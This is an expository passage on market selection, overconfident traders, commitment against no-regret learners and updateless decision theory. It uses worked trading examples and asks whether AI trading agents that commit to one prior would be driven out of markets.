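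Ada's gain is an example of a general result. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, consider players whose beliefs or preferences lead them to maximise something other than their actual payoffs. They prove that in almost every game they consider, and for almost every kind of distortion, some amount of distortion raises a player's actual payoff if the opponent has none. As with Ada's small errors, a player who is already choosing the best action loses almost nothing by changing it slightly, but the opponent's reaction usually has a larger effect on the player's payoff.

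The helpful distortion can be an overestimate or an underestimate. In Ada's market it is an overestimate, and underestimates hurt. The theorem also requires actions that can vary smoothly. If a player's best choice is extreme, such as buying nothing, a slight bias may have no effect.

Heifetz and colleagues contrast their result with Sandroni's theorem that inaccurate traders disappear. In Sandroni's market, nobody reacts to any one trader's beliefs, so an error has a direct cost and no strategic benefit.

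Being helpful in small amounts does not tell us how large an error will become. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, answer this for a game like Ada and Cleo's. They imagine a large population whose members meet at random in pairs. Each person has a fixed error, and types that earn more become more common. The payoff is

(*α* − *b* × other's quantity − own quantity) × own quantity

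where *b* lies between −1 and 1. If every error in some range is present at the start, the whole population converges to one overestimate of *α*:

*b*² *α* ÷ (4 + 2*b* − *b*²)

This error is zero only if *b* is zero, in which case the players do not affect each other. Ada's market is the limiting case in which *α* is 12 and *b* approaches 1, so the error approaches 2.4. Everyone believes the figure is 14.4 and earns about 11.5, against 16 if everyone were right. A lone accurate trader would earn even less, about 10.2, so selection removes accurate traders and leaves the survivors poorer than if everyone were accurate.

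Heifetz and colleagues suggest that this could explain why people cling to beliefs despite contrary evidence. That goes further than the model supports, because *α* never changes in it. A fixed belief of 15 helps Ada only while the true figure is between 10 and 15. If the true figure fell to 6, she would still buy 8 units and lose 8 a round, while Cleo would sell one unit and make a small profit.

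### What competitors must know

Cleo responds to what she thinks Ada will do, so Ada's gain comes from the belief that Cleo attributes to her. Caballé and Sákovics (2003), in *Speculating against an overconfident market*, distinguish the confidence a trader has from the confidence others think she has, and call these private and public confidence. Suppose Ada knows that the figure is 12 but Cleo thinks she believes 15. Cleo buys 3, Ada buys 4.5, and Ada earns 20.25, more than she would if Cleo were right and she did believe 15. If Ada believes 15 and Cleo doesn't know it, Cleo buys 4 and Ada earns 13.75.

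This kind of bluff is hard to keep up in repeated trading, because Cleo can work out from the price that Ada bought 4.5 and not 6. If Ada really held the wrong belief, she would buy 6 every time. She could also know the truth and still buy 6 in every round, which would earn her 18 as well. She needs a commitment that Cleo can rely on, and a wrong belief is only one way to make it.

Cleo doesn't have to know Ada's belief in advance either. Suppose they both start by buying 4, and then Ada becomes convinced of 15. In each later round, both respond to what the other bought in the previous round. Ada earns 13.75 in the first of these rounds and 17.875 in the second, and by the end of the third she has recovered what she lost in the first. Her purchases approach 6 and Cleo's approach 3. Heifetz and colleagues note that in their game, too, simple responses like these lead to the same outcome as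 if the players could see each other's errors.

The advantage disappears when opponents can neither observe an error nor learn about it. Heifetz and colleagues calculate the population's overestimate when players see each other's errors in only some encounters. In the limiting case that matches Ada's market, it is 2.4 if errors are always visible, about 1.26 if they are visible half the time, 0.26 if they are visible a tenth of the time, and zero if they are never visible. In *What to Maximize if You Must*, errors also persist when each player gets only a noisy signal of the other's error, provided the noise is bounded.

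A rival who understands Ada well may decide not to cut her own purchases. Although Ada's belief is fixed, she still buys less whenever she expects Cleo to buy more. If Cleo insists on buying 4.5, Ada settles on 5.25. Cleo then earns about 10.1 instead of 9, and Ada earns 11.8, below the 16 she would earn if both were right and neither tried to lead. Ada therefore gains from her wrong belief against a rival who responds to her latest purchases, but not against one who plans for her reactions.

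Imitators can also undermine committed traders. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes newcomers who copy an inefficient strategy when they meet its users but cooperate with each other. In a population that believes 15, a newcomer would buy 5 and earn 10 against an established trader, while two newcomers who met would each buy 3 and earn 18. Newcomers must be able to recognise each other, and the paper argues that the cost of learning and using such complicated strategies may affect whether those strategies spread.

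### Commitment against no-regret learners

Suppose Ada buys 6 in every round and her opponent is a no-regret learner choosing from a list of possible quantities. The learner doesn't need to model Ada's beliefs. As *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) explains, a no-regret learner who faces a fixed action ends up playing a best response to it, which here is to buy 3. Ada's average profit therefore approaches 18.

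This is her Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by fixing a strategy first and letting the other respond. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a player can always get an average payoff arbitrarily close to this value against a no-regret learner. According to *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), playing the same Stackelberg strategy every round is enough under mild conditions. These guarantees are for a player who fixes a well-chosen strategy, so they don't apply to a trader committed to a belief of 24.

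Ada might do still better by changing her behaviour over time. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes another result by Deng and colleagues about mean-based learners, who almost always choose whatever has worked best on average so far. In some games, an opponent can exploit their slow reactions to earn more than the Stackelberg value, by a total that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. No-swap-regret learners prevent this by ensuring that they could not have done much better by replacing one of their actions with another every time they used it. Against them, no strategy can average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run.

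The guarantee is weaker when there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a player facing two learners earns less than the Stackelberg value. The learners' choices can become correlated, as if they were following a shared signal, so the player can be sure only of a Stackelberg value that allows for this correlation.

### Profit per round and shares of wealth

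None of these models of commitment shows a large trader with a wrong belief reinvesting profits until competitors vanish. The work on no-regret learners adds up payoffs from a game with fixed stakes. Heifetz and colleagues track how common each type is. They suggest that successful types might instead take part in more of the economy's transactions, but in their model a player's past profits do not change the size of their trades.

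According to Palomino and Sadrieh, Wang found in a 2001 paper that funds with overconfident managers grow faster, and that moderately overconfident traders can come to dominate as a group if they start with a large enough share of the population. Easley and colleagues track compounding wealth, but their traders take prices as given and none tries to lead the others.

If Ada and Cleo's profits accumulate, with the same opportunity in every round, Ada's share of the total tends toward two-thirds and neither trader vanishes. A more extreme belief could raise her share while lowering her profit. If she believed 21, she would earn 10 a round and Cleo would earn 1, so her share would tend toward ten-elevenths of a smaller total.

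How a rival should respond depends on whether she cares about profit or her share of wealth. Shares of wealth always add up to one, so a contest between two traders over shares alone is a constant-sum game. Deng and colleagues prove that in such games nobody can average more than the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner, and that this value is no higher than what a player can guarantee without moving first. Ada gets ahead in the example because Cleo buys less to protect her own profit. If Cleo cared about her share instead, she could insist on buying 6. Ada, still believing 15, would then cut her purchases to 4.5, and her profit would fall from 18 to 6.75, while Cleo would still earn 9.

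## How long elimination takes and what has been observed

A trader who is certain to be eliminated eventually may stay rich for centuries. How long elimination takes depends on the size of the trader's error, the number of bets, the amount staked and the other traders in the market.

### Years in a growing economy

Yan calibrated his model of investors who bet on economic growth in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*. When the investors differed only in their beliefs, he found selection "excessively slow". His survival index explains why. Suppose Ada overestimates average growth by *d*, Cleo is right, and both have the same patience and the same *γ*. If growth has volatility *σ*, Ada's consumption relative to Cleo's typically halves in

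2 log 2 × *γσ*² ÷ *d*² years

The table applies this formula to an error of one percentage point. The last column gives the time until Cleo's average lead is twice the typical effect of luck (one standard deviation), if they start level.

| Volatility of growth | Years to halve if *γ* is 1 | Years to halve if *γ* is 3 | Years until Cleo's lead is twice the effect of luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12 | 37 | 144 |
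| 12% | 200 | 599 | 2,304 |

An error of two points would make all these times a quarter as long. Even so, an investor who is wrong only about average growth can easily die before the mistake matters.

Investors who are wrong about many assets lose money much faster than those who are wrong about one. In a model calibrated by Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013) in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20 per cent loses almost 95 per cent of their consumption and wealth in about 25 years. They estimate the welfare cost at about 40 per cent of the economy's total wealth. By contrast, earlier studies found modest underperformance in economies with one asset.

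The number of bets can account for a difference of this size. Suppose a stock has a volatility of 20 per cent and an expected return 6 points above the interest rate, and Ada misjudges that premium by a fifth, or 1.2 points. With logarithmic utility, her wealth would take almost 1,700 years to fall to a twentieth of Cleo's. If she made the same error about each of 100 unrelated stocks, it would take only about 17 years, because the relative entropies of separate errors add up.

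Stocks usually move together, which can make errors more or less costly. Suppose two stocks have a correlation of 0.9. If Ada overestimates one and underestimates the other, she bets heavily on the difference between two nearly identical stocks and loses ten times as fast as she would if they were unrelated. If she overestimates both, she loses only about half as fast as with unrelated stocks.

### How the error and the rival set the pace

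Easley and colleagues estimate how long a trader with a slightly wrong forecast can expect to hold more than half the wealth against one competitor. If the forecast is wrong by *ε*, its relative entropy is at least 2*ε*². The trader's expected regret therefore grows by at least that much a round, and the lead lasts until about the round *τ* at which

competitor's regret after *τ* rounds = 2*ε*²*τ* + regret of a trader who knows the truth

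This equation implies that the time is at most of the order of 1/*ε*² against a competitor with constant regret, 1/*ε*³ against one whose regret grows like log *T*, and 1/*ε*⁴ against one whose regret grows like √*T*.

Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.7 and Iris always forecasts 0.71. Her relative entropy is about 0.00024 a round. The table shows when different learners catch up with her if they start with equal wealth and the event occurs in exactly 70 per cent of rounds.

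| Competitor | Regret | Rounds needed to catch up with Iris |
|---|---|---|
| Dora, who considers 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 | settles at 1.1 | about 4,600 |
| Emil, who considers every probability | about ½ log *T* | about 20,000 |
| A slower learner | √*T* | about 17 million |

For Emil, the leading terms give ½ log *T* = 0.00024*T*, which has a solution at about *T* = 20,600. The exact figure is just under 20,000.

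The bound of 1/*ε*³ is loose. For Iris, 1/*ε*³ is a million, 50 times the actual figure. Halving her error, by changing her forecast to 0.705, would multiply the bound by eight, but Emil would need about 93,000 rounds, less than five times as many as before. Against a competitor like him, the time grows like 1/*ε*² multiplied by the logarithm of 1/*ε*.

These orders of magnitude also leave out constants, so a trader can't use them to work out how many rounds to expect. In a simulation by Easley and colleagues, a Bayesian with an error of 0.1 led for about half of the first 10,000 rounds. They consider this consistent with their estimate for a competitor with logarithmic regret, although 1/*ε*³ is only 1,000 for that error.

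The same arithmetic gives the largest error a trader's fixed forecast can have without putting him behind Emil after a given number of rounds. With average luck, Ben's forecast of 0.6 keeps him level with Emil after 100 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, a forecast must be within about 1.4 percentage points of the truth to keep a trader level or ahead, and after a million, within 0.17 points. In a market that closes after a few hundred bets, a decent fixed forecast is therefore better than starting with no knowledge and learning.

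### How luck hides a small error

In the next table, Iris and Emil start with equal wealth. The middle column shows the result if the event occurs in exactly 70 per cent of rounds, and the last column allows for chance variation in how often it occurs.

| Rounds | Who is richer with average luck | Chance that Emil is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Iris, by 9 times | 4% |
| 1,000 | Iris, by 22 times | 3% |
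| 10,000 | Iris, by 8 times | 21% |
| 20,000 | neither | 50% |
| 50,000 | Emil, by 890 times | 95% |
| 100,000 | Emil, by 110 million times | over 99.9% |

Iris gains an early lead because Emil knows nothing at the start. Her lead grows for 2,100 rounds, until his expected loss per round has fallen to match hers. It peaks at about 24 times his wealth and then shrinks.

Luck matters a great deal over 20,000 rounds. Iris's expected loss relative to Cleo, who knows the true probability, is about 4.8 in log wealth, which would leave Cleo 125 times richer. The standard deviation is about 3.1, or a factor of 23 in wealth. If the event occurs 14,100 times instead of the expected 14,000, Iris and Cleo finish with equal wealth. Iris has about one chance in sixteen of finishing ahead of Cleo.

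For a fixed forecast with a small error, Cleo's expected lead reaches two standard deviations after roughly

8 ÷ *I*(forecast) rounds

This is about 33,000 rounds for Iris and 300 for Ada, whose forecast is 0.8. A statistician watching the same outcomes would need about as long to tell the forecasts apart, because the ratio of the traders' wealth equals the likelihood ratio the statistician would use. Anyone who finds Iris's error after 1,000 rounds must have information besides the outcomes.

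A trader who makes 250 bets a year takes 80 years to make 20,000, but an automated trader might make them in a day. The bets have to depend on separate outcomes, because a thousand trades on the same piece of news give little more evidence than one.

A trader can also last longer by staking less. If Iris bets only a tenth of her wealth each round and the price is already close to 0.7, her loss is about a hundredth as large, because it depends on the square of how far her overall position is from the correct one. She would gain no such advantage over Emil if he staked as little, since he would also lose less from his own early mistakes.

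### When wealth and influence decline at different speeds

Traders can stop affecting prices much sooner than they lose their wealth. *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, by Easley and Yang, studies investors who all have correct beliefs. One group is loss-averse, which means they care directly about gains and losses on their shares and dislike losses more than they like equal gains. In the calibrated economies, loss-averse investors keep on average more than half of their initial share of total wealth after 100 years. They stop influencing the reward for holding shares much sooner, because they choose not to hold any.

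Loss-averse investors vanish because they are too cautious, so a slow loss of wealth share need not come from a wrong belief. Small differences in saving can reverse this loss. Easley and Yang find that loss-averse investors can dominate if their patience parameter is 2 per cent higher than the other group's. They can also dominate if their elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 0.7 and the other group's is 0.5, a difference that raises their saving rate by almost two percentage points.

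Overconfident investors can keep their wealth and influence for a long time. *What Can Rational Investors Do About Excessive Volatility and Sentiment Fluctuations?* (Dumas, Kurshev and Uppal, 2005) models a market in which some investors always believe that a public signal carries information about economic growth, although it is pure noise. They revise their forecasts but never their view of the signal. They are too optimistic after some signals and too pessimistic after others, and these swings make share prices more volatile.

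Rational investors can see that the price is wrong but don't know how long it will stay wrong. If they bet against it, they can lose money if the overconfident investors become even more extreme before the price corrects. They therefore hold fewer shares than they would in a calmer market, unless they are extremely optimistic about growth, and buy long-term bonds as protection. Dumas and colleagues conclude that a few rational investors are not enough to remove the excess volatility, and that even a moderate-sized group of overconfident investors can survive for a long time.

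### Biased beliefs in the laboratory

In *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?*, Kendall and Oprea (2018) tested the market selection hypothesis in an experiment. Subjects divided their wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on a difficult reasoning problem. Most subjects in the main treatment formed severely biased beliefs. Because subjects chose how much to consume, biased traders had a chance to survive by investing more than their less biased competitors.

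The study concerns errors in Bayesian reasoning, and Kendall and Oprea list the Monty Hall problem among its topics. In that problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. Switching wins with probability 2/3, but many people think the probability is 1/2 either way.

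This error is much larger than Iris's. Suppose one security pays if switching wins and the other pays if staying wins. A trader who assigns each outcome a probability of 1/2 loses 0.057 a round in log wealth relative to one who knows the correct probabilities, so their relative wealth typically halves every 12 rounds. After 30 rounds, the mistaken trader still has about one chance in six of being ahead by luck.

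If nine out of ten traders made this mistake and all started with equal wealth, the accurate minority would need about 39 rounds of average luck to own half the wealth. But if the accurate traders saved 90 per cent of their wealth each round, the mistaken ones could keep up by saving just over 95 per cent. An experimenter who recorded only final wealth could not tell whether mistaken traders had survived because selection had failed, because they saved more or because the session was too short.

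People can also limit the effect of their mistakes by choosing not to trade. In *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea ran betting markets, auctions and committees based on 15 classic tasks that produce cognitive errors. Letting subjects choose how strongly to take part greatly reduced some errors in the group results and had no effect on others. Much of the difference depended on how well people could judge their own performance. In some tasks, those who did better were also much more confident.

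When traders with inaccurate beliefs doubt themselves and bet less, selection works immediately, before anyone loses money. Suppose half the wealth in a market belongs to traders who believe an event has probability 1/2, and the other half to traders who know the probability is 2/3. If everyone bets everything, the price is 0.583. If the mistaken traders bet only a quarter of their wealth, the price is 0.633. Losses alone would take about 24 rounds to move the price that far.

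But their caution also protects their wealth. When the price is close to 2/3, staking a quarter of their money cuts their losses to about a sixteenth, so they remain in the market much longer. If mistaken people are as confident as everyone else, their doubts will not correct the price, and only their losses can reduce their influence. The experiments by Enke and colleagues are therefore evidence about who chooses to take part, not about who eventually owns the wealth.

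### Why losses are weak evidence of wrong beliefs

Even a long record of trading losses doesn't show that an investor's forecasts are wrong. Suppose Cleo knows that the probability is 0.7 but pays a fee of 0.1 per cent of her wealth each round, while Iris pays nothing. The fee costs Cleo about four times as much as Iris's error costs Iris. After 20,000 rounds, Cleo is typically more than three million times poorer than Iris.

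An accurate trader who spends an extra 0.024 per cent of their wealth each round falls behind as fast, on average, as Iris does through her error. A trader who knows that the probability is 0.7 but bets 71 per cent on the event because they enjoy the risk will have exactly the same wealth as Iris in every round.

To separate these causes, a researcher needs each trader's profits before fees, spending and stake sizes, and ideally their stated forecasts. The researcher also has to follow individuals, because if newcomers keep replacing traders who run out of money, the group can lose year after year even though each member is eventually eliminated. A study that includes only accounts that are still open leaves out many of the traders whom selection has already removed.

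Prices might show signs of selection before any trader is eliminated. Easley and colleagues point out that traders who bet heavily on an asset gain wealth when it pays off, so they have more money to bet on it next time. This raises the asset's price after good results and adds to momentum, the tendency of price changes to continue in the same direction. But traders who learn also invest more in assets that have paid off, so momentum alone isn't enough to tell whether wealth has moved between traders or traders have changed their beliefs.

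### What cheaper AI trading might change

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, argues that AI will make disciplined trading cheaper without necessarily eliminating traders who rely on emotion or rules of thumb. The argument comes from a model with two types of trader, whose shares of the market grow or shrink according to how well each type performs. In one numerical example, if disciplined traders have a share *x* of the market, the two types grow at the rates

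disciplined traders: 1 + (1 − *x*) − their trading costs

other traders: 1 + 0.6*x* − their trading costs

Disciplined traders do better when there are many mistakes to exploit, while the others do better when many disciplined traders keep prices accurate and take the other side of their trades. If trading costs disciplined traders 0.4 and the others nothing, the market settles with 37.5 per cent disciplined traders. If AI reduces that cost to zero, their share rises to 62.5 per cent. They make up the whole market only if trading costs the others at least 0.6 more than it costs disciplined traders.

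Zhang also considers the case where many traders use similar data and models. They might then all react at once and harm one another, making the mixture of types unstable. One type would take over, and which one would depend on the initial mixture.

These conclusions depend heavily on the assumed growth rates. In the betting markets of Ada, Ben and Cleo, a mistaken trader who bets their own forecast in full keeps losing even when the price is accurate. Zhang's other traders persist because Zhang assumes that disciplined competitors help them enough to offset such losses. Zhang's paper uses no trading data and represents AI only through assumptions about trading costs and how the two types of trader affect each other. It therefore provides no evidence of how the wealth of actual AI traders changes over time, or whether those that learn outlast those that do not.

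## What the results imply for an AI agent that commits to one prior

A developer could build an AI trader that learns from outcomes, as Dora and Emil do, or one that repeats the same forecast for ever, as Ada does. Some writers on decision theory favour an agent that adopts one prior at the start and never revises it. This agent sounds more like Ada, but in an ordinary betting market it can learn as well as any Bayesian. It therefore need not lose its money to competitors who learn, even if markets shift wealth to traders with accurate beliefs. It behaves differently from a Bayesian only in cases that the theorems about market selection leave out.

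### Updateless agents

The idea grew out of a puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, a being that never lies and can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. After heads, it pays a person $10,000, but only if that person would have handed over $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the $100.

Being willing to pay is worth $4,950 on average when judged before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs $100. Nesov rules out the usual ways to avoid this conflict. The person did not know about the deal before the toss, so they could not have signed a contract penalising them for refusing. They will never meet Omega again. The coin was bound to land tails, so there is no parallel world worth counting in which somebody receives the $10,000.

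The two most common decision theories each give inconsistent advice here. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory judges it by what it would be evidence of. According to the LessWrong forum's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, both recommend agreeing if Omega asks before the coin toss and refusing once the coin has landed tails.

Five months later, Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a theory under which the agent pays, later known as updateless decision theory. Dai describes an AI with a list of programs, each a complete description of a possible world, and preferences about how those programs run. When the AI observes something, it keeps every program at its original weight, even those that conflict with the observation. It works out how each possible response would affect all the programs and picks the best response.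 The AI can ignore a program if the observation never occurs in it and nothing there depends on the response. But in Nesov's puzzle the response to tails affects what Omega does after heads, so heads still counts with its original weight of one half.

An updateless agent, then, chooses a policy, which is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. It picks the policy that is best under its prior and follows it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the calculation:

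expected utility of a policy = sum over all histories of (probability of the history under that policy × utility of the history)

The agent can finish this calculation before it observes anything, and then it only has to look up what the policy prescribes. Dai's first version instead chose each response separately, as the observations came in. *Another attempt to explain UDT* likewise notes that in Nesov's puzzle, learning that the coin landed tails changes nothing in the calculation.

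### Why an updateless agent can still learn

An agent that never revises its prior can still change its forecasts. In Dai's example, balls are drawn one at a time from an urn that starts with five red and five white, and an AI forecasts the colour of each. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The best policy is to set the probability of red to the proportion of red balls still in the urn. In Dai's sample run, the forecast of red starts at 0.5, falls to 0.375 after two red balls and returns to 0.5 after two white ones. The AI finds this policy without applying Bayes' rule, by choosing the one that scores best on average over all the orders in which the balls could appear.

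A Kelly bettor faces the same problem, because they can't change the prices and can only improve the log score of their own bets.

Suppose Uma is an updateless trader with logarithmic utility. Like Dora, she starts with equal weight on probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Before the market opens, she decides what to bet in the second round if the event occurs in the first. Her prior gives a probability of 0.497 to two occurrences and 0.203 to one occurrence followed by a non-occurrence. If she plans to bet a fraction *a* of her wealth on the event, this part of the plan contributes

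0.497 log *a* + 0.203 log(1 − *a*)

to her expected log wealth. The best choice is 0.497 ÷ (0.497 + 0.203), or about 0.71. Dora waits for the first outcome, applies Bayes' rule and bets the same amount.

The two methods agree because nothing Uma does after an occurrence affects her wealth in histories that began with a non-occurrence. Those histories keep their original weight in her calculation but contribute the same amount whatever she plans. Only the histories consistent with what she has seen affect her choice, and dividing their prior probabilities gives the conditional probability that a Bayesian would use.

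The same holds in a complete market where traders also choose how much to consume. The efficiency condition, as Blume and colleagues write it, contains only the probability that each trader initially gave to the whole history, with no separate term for the trader's later beliefs. An updateless trader therefore makes the same trades as a Bayesian with the same prior, preferences and initial wealth.

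Uma's survival depends on how much probability her prior gave the actual history, compared with the other traders' priors. If the true probability is 0.7 and she trades against Cleo, she survives with Dora's prior and slowly vanishes with Emil's. If her prior puts all its weight on 0.8, she bets exactly as Ada does and loses her money just as fast. A Bayesian with that prior would do the same, so updating would not have saved her.

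### A deal that depends on one coin toss

Updateless traders and Bayesians act differently when what a trader would do in one history affects what that trader receives in another. The following invented example adapts Nesov's puzzle to a market in which wealth compounds.

Uma and Rex start with equal wealth, have the same prior and place the same bets. A predictor tosses a fair coin once. After heads, the predictor adds 2 per cent to a trader's wealth every round, provided that the trader would have paid 1 per cent every round after tails. Neither trader hears of the deal until the coin has landed. Rex is a Bayesian who judges the deal by what can still happen, so he refuses to pay after tails. Uma follows the policy that was best before the toss. For someone who pays, the deal's contribution to expected growth is

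½ log 1.02 + ½ log 0.99 ≈ 0.0049 a round

It is zero for someone who refuses, so Uma pays. After 500 payments, she has about 0.66 per cent of Rex's wealth if the coin landed tails, or about 20,000 times his wealth if it landed heads. As the rounds continue, the toss determines whose share of their combined wealth shrinks towards zero.

Uma and Rex give every history the same probability, including the correct probability for the coin, so inaccurate beliefs do not explain their results in the predictor's deal. Because they are also equally patient, they have the same survival index, and their relative wealth would never change in an ordinary complete market. The selection theorems do not cover the predictor's deal because they assume that a trader's wealth in a history depends on the bets, prices and outcomes in that history. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* lists independent bets made one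 after another as a further assumption behind the Kelly criterion, but all 500 of Uma's payments depend on a single toss.

Small changes to the deal reverse the result. One is for the predictor to toss a new coin every round. Another is to keep the single toss but make the deal symmetric, so that whichever side comes up, a trader can pay 1 per cent a round, and receives 2 per cent a round if they would also have paid after the other side.

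| Deal | Uma's wealth after 500 rounds for every 1 Rex has |
|---|---|
| One toss, which lands heads | about 20,000 |
| One toss, which lands tails | 0.0066 |
| A new toss every round, with average luck | about 11 |
| One toss, symmetric deal | about 131, whichever side comes up |

With a new toss every round, the gains and losses average out, and Rex vanishes with probability one. This may explain a difference in people's intuitions. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also writes on decision theory, argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega were a regular part of their environment.

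The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it is equally reliable about traders who would pay and traders who would refuse. Judged before the toss, paying in the single-toss deal is then worthwhile if the predictor is right more than about 75 per cent of the time. In Nesov's version, where the prize is a hundred times the payment, anything above 50.5 per cent is enough for someone who cares only about the average gain in dollars.

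The agent's prior also has to cover other predictors. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", a predictor that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Someone certain to meet one of the two should be willing to pay Omega only if the probability of meeting No-mega is below about one third.

Such deals are hard to arrange in a large anonymous market, where, as Blume and colleagues remark, a trader may have no idea who is on the other side. AI agents might encounter such deals more often than people do. Dai's theory concerns an agent that knows its own source code, and any program that runs the same code on the same input gets the same output. A firm with a copy of an agent's program could run it to find out whether the agent would pay after tails.

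For people, the nearest equivalent is an unwritten promise. Another reader of Nesov's post described a neighbour who buys a $100 lottery ticket for someone who is out. Only two tickets are left, one of them worth $10,000, and he picks the other. Many people would repay him the $100 if he asked. But others replied that people might pay to stay on good terms with the neighbour, and that it isn't clear he would have withheld the prize from someone who wouldn't have repaid him.

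### The argument from market selection

Someone who accepts the market selection hypothesis might argue that an agent with a fixed prior will keep making mistakes that its competitors learn to avoid, so a developer who wants an agent to last should build one that revises its beliefs.

The argument that market selection would eliminate an AI agent that commits to one prior rests on a confusion between a committed prior and a fixed forecast. An updateless trader learns as fast as an updating trader with the same prior. Even for an agent that does repeat a wrong forecast, the argument depends on several more assumptions, which AI agents may not satisfy.

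The results require wealth to compound, for example, but many AI agents would trade with an operator's money. Suppose that operators give Ada and Cleo 100 each at the start of every round and collect whatever is left at the end. If the true probability is 0.7, the price stays at 0.75 and Ada loses 1.33 a round on average. But she never runs out of money, and her forecast affects the price as much in the thousandth round as in the first.

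Outside funding can also replace the money an agent loses. Blume and Easley discuss this for firms. If markets are complete and all investors have correct expectations, nobody funds a firm that fails to maximise profits, so it never produces anything. If some investors are mistaken, they may fund such a firm, and its survival then depends on theirs. Similarly, a losing AI agent can continue for as long as its backers have money and remain confident in it.

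Backers may also abandon the wrong agent. After 1,000 rounds, an operator comparing Emil with Iris, whose fixed forecast is slightly wrong, would usually keep Iris, even though Emil overtakes her in the long run.

Another assumption is that the agent's rivals are more accurate. If every agent in a market runs the same model and forecasts 0.8, no wealth moves between them, however wrong the forecast is. Better forecasts may also cost money. Blume and Easley report Sciubba's 2005 result that uninformed traders do not vanish when informed traders have to pay for their information. An agent that relies on its prior could similarly save money on data and computing. A mistaken agent that gives some weight to the price can also survive against rivals who err in the opposite direction, as Ada did against Ben.

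Rivals must also be equally patient, but an AI agent does not need to consume. Suppose an agent with Iris's forecast reinvests all its wealth, while its human rivals know the true probability but spend 3 per cent of their wealth every year. The agent keeps pace with them if it makes no more than about 126 bets a year. If it makes 1,000, it loses about 24 per cent in log wealth a year through its inaccurate forecast and gains only 3 per cent by saving. Running costs would reduce the advantage from saving.

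The argument also requires a complete market in which the agent can bet all its future earnings. An operator or exchange can prevent this by limiting how much the agent can borrow. Blume and colleagues point out that a transaction cost only slows the losses.

If all these conditions held, an agent with a wrong fixed forecast would lose nearly all its wealth in the history that actually occurred. That loss counts against the agent's choices only if the agent should have cared mainly about that history.

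### Whether ruin shows that an agent chose badly

An agent can reply that it accepted ruin in histories it thought unlikely in exchange for more wealth in the others. Even the traders who end up rich accept this tradeoff.

A trader with a mistaken fixed belief sees its losses as bad luck. Blume and colleagues simulate two traders who share one unit of income each round. The true probability of a state is 0.5, which one trader knows, while the other always believes it is 0.55. Over 100 rounds, the second trader's consumption falls on average from 0.493 to 0.432, and that trader ends up owing about three years' average income. Halfway through, despite the losses so far, the second trader still expects to prosper and is certain of eventually consuming almost all the income.

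Judged by the true probabilities, the second trader's outcome is as bad as permanently consuming about 6 per cent less than they would have if both traders had been right. Eventual ruin hardly affects that figure, because with the simulation's discount factor of 0.96, consumption 100 rounds ahead has less than 2 per cent of the weight of consumption today. An agent that discounts the future this heavily has little reason to avoid ruin that is centuries away.

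A trader who grows richer doesn't necessarily have good judgement either. When the same two traders can trade only a riskless bond, the mistaken one happens to be pessimistic and saves too much. That trader's average wealth grows to 1.76 years' income in 100 rounds, but they postpone so much consumption that they are worse off than the accurate trader when welfare is calculated using the true probabilities.

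Decision theorists disagree about whether wealth is a test of rationality. In one version of Newcomb's problem, a person sees two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if a predictor expected the person to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that taking one box is rational because people who do so end up better off. *On Functional Decision Theory* accepts that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million and that most people who take both leave with $1,000. It still recommends taking both, because doing so yields $1,000 more whatever the boxes contain.

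In Newcomb's problem, therefore, judging choices by wealth favours a commitment to take one box. In Nesov's puzzle, it can favour either choice, because Uma does better than Rex if both sides of the coin count and worse if only tails does. According to LessWrong, Nesov observed that the slogan "Rationalists Should Win" could be read as advice not to pay.

Selection depends only on the history that occurs, which might seem good enough when almost every history turns out alike. *Kelly isn't just about logarithmic utility* points out that most arguments for Kelly betting that appeal to repeated bets assume we care about typical outcomes, whereas a strict Bayesian cares about the average outcome. If the predictor tosses a new coin every round, both standards favour paying. With only one toss, half the outcomes make Uma enormously rich and half ruin her, so neither is typical.

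The effect of selection on a group depends on whether its members all face the same coin toss. Suppose 1,000 traders follow Uma's policy and 1,000 follow Rex's, all starting with equal wealth, and the predictor tosses a separate coin for each trader. After 500 rounds, about half of Uma's followers each have less than 1 per cent of what one of Rex's followers has, but Uma's group as a whole owns nearly all the wealth. If the predictor instead tosses one coin for everybody and it lands tails, Uma's group owns less than 1 per cent of the wealth.

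### Developers who doubt the prior

If the agent is ruined, its defence is less convincing to a developer who does not share its prior. Ada can say that she was certain of 0.8, but a developer who thought 0.7 was also possible would not have accepted the same risk.

The case for building updateless agents also depends on what developers believe. A comment under Dai's post suggests that an AI should respond to each observation as its creator would have wanted, had they had time to work out the best responses in advance. By that standard it should pay after tails, because a policy of paying maximised the creator's expected utility when they wrote the code. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* similarly describes the agent as cooperating with its past self. Under either account, the agent has no protection if its creator or past self had poor judgement.

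According to LessWrong, developers have a reason to settle the matter before the agent starts work, because an agent that would agree to a deal beforehand but refuse it afterwards has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. But if they settle it by giving the agent a narrow prior, the agent may have no reason to widen that prior later.

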